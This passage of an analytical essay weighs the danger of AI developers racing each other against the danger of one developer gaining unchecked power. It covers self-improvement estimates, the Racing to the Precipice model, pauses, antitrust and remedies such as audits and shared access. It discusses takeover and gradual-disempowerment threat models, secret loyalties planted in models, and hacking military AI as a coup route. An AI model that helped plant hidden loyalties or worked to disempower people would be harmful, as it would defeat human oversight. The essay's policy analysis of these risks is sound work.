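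The argument depends on AI replacing people almost completely. If a company automates 90% of its jobs, the people in the remaining 10% may be the ones it needs most. Nobody knows when AI might go further. In a survey that Hadshar cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year difference is probably due mostly to their wording.

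### How quickly a lead could grow

A small lead would matter much more if AI began to improve faster. Suppose a rival is four months behind the leader. If capability doubles every four months, the leader's model is twice as capable. If capability doubles every month, it doubles four times in those four months, and the leader's model is 16 times as capable.

This gap might not last. Suppose the leader speeds up first, because its AI has become good enough to do research, and the rival reaches the same point four months later. The leader's models become 16 times as capable as the rival's, and the gap stays that size while both companies' models double in capability every month. If progress then slows to its old pace, the gap shrinks back to 2 times within four months. A temporary gap could still be dangerous if someone used it to gain power that others couldn't take back. The figure of 16 is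 also hard to interpret, since a model that can complete tasks 16 times as long doesn't give its owner 16 times as much power.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated whether advances in AI already speed up AI research enough to cause such an acceleration. A better model helps researchers find more efficient algorithms, which make the next model better. The economists call the acceleration self-sustaining if this loop can keep speeding up progress without more people or chips.

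Their estimate has three parts:

- Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year, so doubling the effort should roughly double the efficiency.
- Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to make research about twice as productive, which requires a gain of roughly 15% per point.

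The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. If those 16 points account for the whole improvement, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would make research only about 47% more productive, and the acceleration would fade.

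Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain even further below 15%. But 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The economists therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They also acknowledge that the data are poor and that their model may be wrong.

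Even a strong feedback loop in AI development could stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, but further progress then depends on the other process, which AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Shortages of chips, electricity or data could also end it, and so could public opposition. Local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

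But a lead can widen even if AI never does research on its own. A better model earns more money, which buys more chips, which help train a better model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at AI companies. Rivals can do the same, so the lead widens only if the leader earns more from its better model than they earn from theirs, or can raise more from investors.

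A lead could also be narrow. The economists expect any acceleration to come first in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A company far ahead only in these could not run a government, but it might be able to break into other people's computers. Hadshar lists hacking military AI systems as one route to a coup.

### Why more rivals could mean less caution

Rivals can restrain a leader, but they can also push it to take risks. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make a disaster more likely.

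A version with two teams shows why. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. A team's speed is its skill minus its level of precaution, and the faster team wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

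Suppose both teams know that one is ahead by 0.3 in skill. If the leader takes full precautions, the other team can win by reducing its own to just under 0.7. The leader then has to cut its precautions to stay in front, and both keep cutting until the slower team has nothing to gain from overtaking, which happens when the leader's precautions equal 0.3/e. If e is 1, they fall to 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, they fall only to 0.6 and the chance is 40%.

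More teams make the race closer. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of n teams leads the second best by an average of 1/(n + 1). When e is 1, the results are as follows:

| Teams | Average lead | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No rival | 0% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% |

These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of real danger. In the model, most of the increase comes from adding the second team, so reducing the number of frontier developers from five to two would help much less than reducing it from two to one.

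*Racing to the precipice* also found that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to hurry. This complicates the case for AI companies being more open. An encyclopedia entry, *ai race*, adds that publicising the result might do harm by encouraging secrecy and making it harder for teams to trust each other. Companies could avoid part of this problem by giving sensitive information to auditors or officials instead of to their rivals.

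Some evidence suggests that competition reduces caution. For example, Boeing cut testing hours while under pressure from Airbus. But Anthropic delayed a new model in late 2026 even though its rivals were close. A company that saw losing as equal to disaster wouldn't have done that. AI companies also haven't faced one decisive race, since the lead has changed many times. And a company that causes a serious accident can lose customers to its competitors.

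The model also understates the danger of a lone developer. In the model, precautions only take time, so a team without rivals adopts all of them. In reality they also cost money, so a monopoly could skimp on safety to increase its profits, and its customers could not switch to a competitor.

### One project or an agreed pace

Some people think only one project should build the most advanced AI, because a race between developers would be dangerous. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed giving this work to a Multinational AGI Consortium, whose member states would forbid it everywhere else. The consortium would have no rivals, so it could take as long as it needed to work on safety.

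This works only if every country able to build advanced AI takes part. A single US project might end the race between American companies but intensify the one with China. In the story about Apex AI, the US government merges the country's AI projects for this reason, and Apex's executives then gain power through the merged project. In 2024, Hadshar and Davidson objected to a single Western project mainly because it would concentrate power, and they were unsure whether it would reduce racing.

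The quality of supervision would also depend on the government. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, who want to divide power over AI between several kinds of institution, acknowledge that their proposals assume a liberal democracy. A state without independent courts or a free press would supervise a single dominant AI project poorly.

A less drastic option is for several developers to agree to slow down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and Altman agreed that this was necessary. A company that pauses alone loses part of its lead, but if every developer pauses for the same length of time, the gaps between them stay the same.

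But a joint pause also protects the leader's position. Suppose a small developer is about to release a model that would attract many of the leader's customers. A joint 90-day delay on all new models would let the leader keep those customers longer, whether or not anyone used the time to make the models safer. The companies would also have to discuss their plans to agree on a pace, and they could use the same meetings to agree on prices or on what to tell legislators.

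US courts are suspicious of agreements between rivals to limit competition, even when the stated reason is safety. In the 1970s a national society of engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978 and held that companies can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

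A law that sets the pace for every developer would avoid most of these problems. Legislators could decide how long a delay should last, publish their reasons and change the rule if it mainly helped the largest companies. The companies would still have strong reasons to influence the details, and the law would apply only in the countries that adopted it.

### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides could accept that racing causes accidents and that unchecked power invites abuse. They mainly disagree about whether outsiders could still supervise a developer with no close rival.

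Some made-up probabilities show how much depends on this:

| Arrangement | Chance of a serious accident | Chance of serious abuse of power if there is no accident | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rivals | 25% | 5% | 29% |
| One developer, well supervised | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| One developer, badly supervised | 10% | 40% | 46% |

In this example, a single developer is always less likely than several rivals to cause an accident, but it can still be either the safest arrangement or the most dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out what the winner might do after a safe victory, and treats any such victory as a success apart from the losers' disappointment.

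The companies' record so far supports neither side fully. The attorneys general changed OpenAI's restructuring, but OpenAI relied on human staff, needed the courts to recognise its contracts, and had competitors ready to take its customers. A developer far ahead of everyone else might be harder to restrain. No one knows, either, whether a government project would be better supervised than a private one, since the government would be supervising itself.

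Some researchers think that people could lose control whether there is one developer or many. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. If AI systems did most of the work, made most of the decisions and produced most of the culture, these institutions might slowly stop responding to what people want, without anyone staging a coup. Competition could speed this up, because a company that insisted on human decisions might lose business to one that didn't.

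*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a sequence in which AI takes over important decisions, people lose meaningful influence, and then they lose any realistic way to get it back. Handing decisions to AI is only the first step, so it isn't enough to show that the rest is happening. A tax office that delegates its work to AI can still reverse the decision if it could return to human staff within a month, but it is in a much weaker position if it has dismissed everyone who understood the tax system. This kind of dependence can be measured, which makes the argument easier to test than most claims about coups.

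### Comparing the remedies

Some remedies for concentrated power would make racing worse:

| Remedy | What it checks | Main cost | Likely effect on racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust action | Control over customers, suppliers and rivals | Years in court, and some loss of efficiency | May increase it by preserving more rivals |
| Open-weight release | Exclusive access to a model | Nobody can recall a dangerous model | May increase it by shrinking the leader's advantage |
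| Public computing | Researchers' dependence on companies | Public money, and officials decide who benefits | Small, unless the state trains frontier models itself |
| Outside audits | Hidden loyalties and unsafe practices | Delay, and a risk of leaked secrets | May reduce it if every developer has to pass |
| Shared government access | Secret use by company insiders | Officials could misuse the models too | Small within a country, but it could alarm other governments |
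| Divided power inside a company | A leader acting alone | Slower decisions | May slow that company but not its rivals |

Antitrust law is poorly suited to the danger of a sudden lead because it is slow. The search case against Google took almost five years from lawsuit to remedy, while a lead that mattered might last only a few months. Antitrust law is better suited to preventing dominance, for example by stopping a leading developer from buying its closest rival or signing exclusive contracts for chips.

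Releasing an open-weight model lets many people inspect it and prevents a few insiders from having exclusive use of it. However, running a million copies of a model takes far more computing power than running one, so the companies with the most computing power would still have the largest AI workforce. Criminals can also remove a published model's safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model if someone later finds a dangerous ability. Open release therefore makes most sense for models a little behind the frontier, whose dangers are better understood, but these models do the least to reduce a leader's advantage.

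Public computing would help academics study large models without asking a company for permission. It could produce the independent experts that auditors and regulators need, though it would do little to restrain a company directly. A government that built enough computing power to compete at the frontier would become another developer in the race.

Shared access would work best if it extended beyond the president and the armed forces. Davidson and his co-authors recommend giving several groups access to powerful AI, so that no single group can use it against the others. If the courts and the legislature had models as capable as the Pentagon's, they could more easily notice when officials misused their own models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why this matters, since the company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance in the United States.

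The simplest measure inside a company is to require several people to approve any change to a model's training or instructions, and to keep a record that none of them can delete. This would make it much harder to introduce a secret loyalty. xAI blamed two of the changes to Grok on employees acting without approval, which suggests that these rules are not yet universal. Such rules depend on having enough people who understand the work and are willing to object, so they would weaken as AI replaced staff. Embedded evaluators could partly make up for this if the company couldn't dismiss them.

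Outside audits and shared access seem the most useful of these remedies while the larger disagreement remains unsettled, because they would help whether there is one developer or several and don't require more companies to race. Governments would need to make them compulsory before any company had a large lead, because a developer with close rivals and many human employees has reasons to accept supervision that it might not have later.
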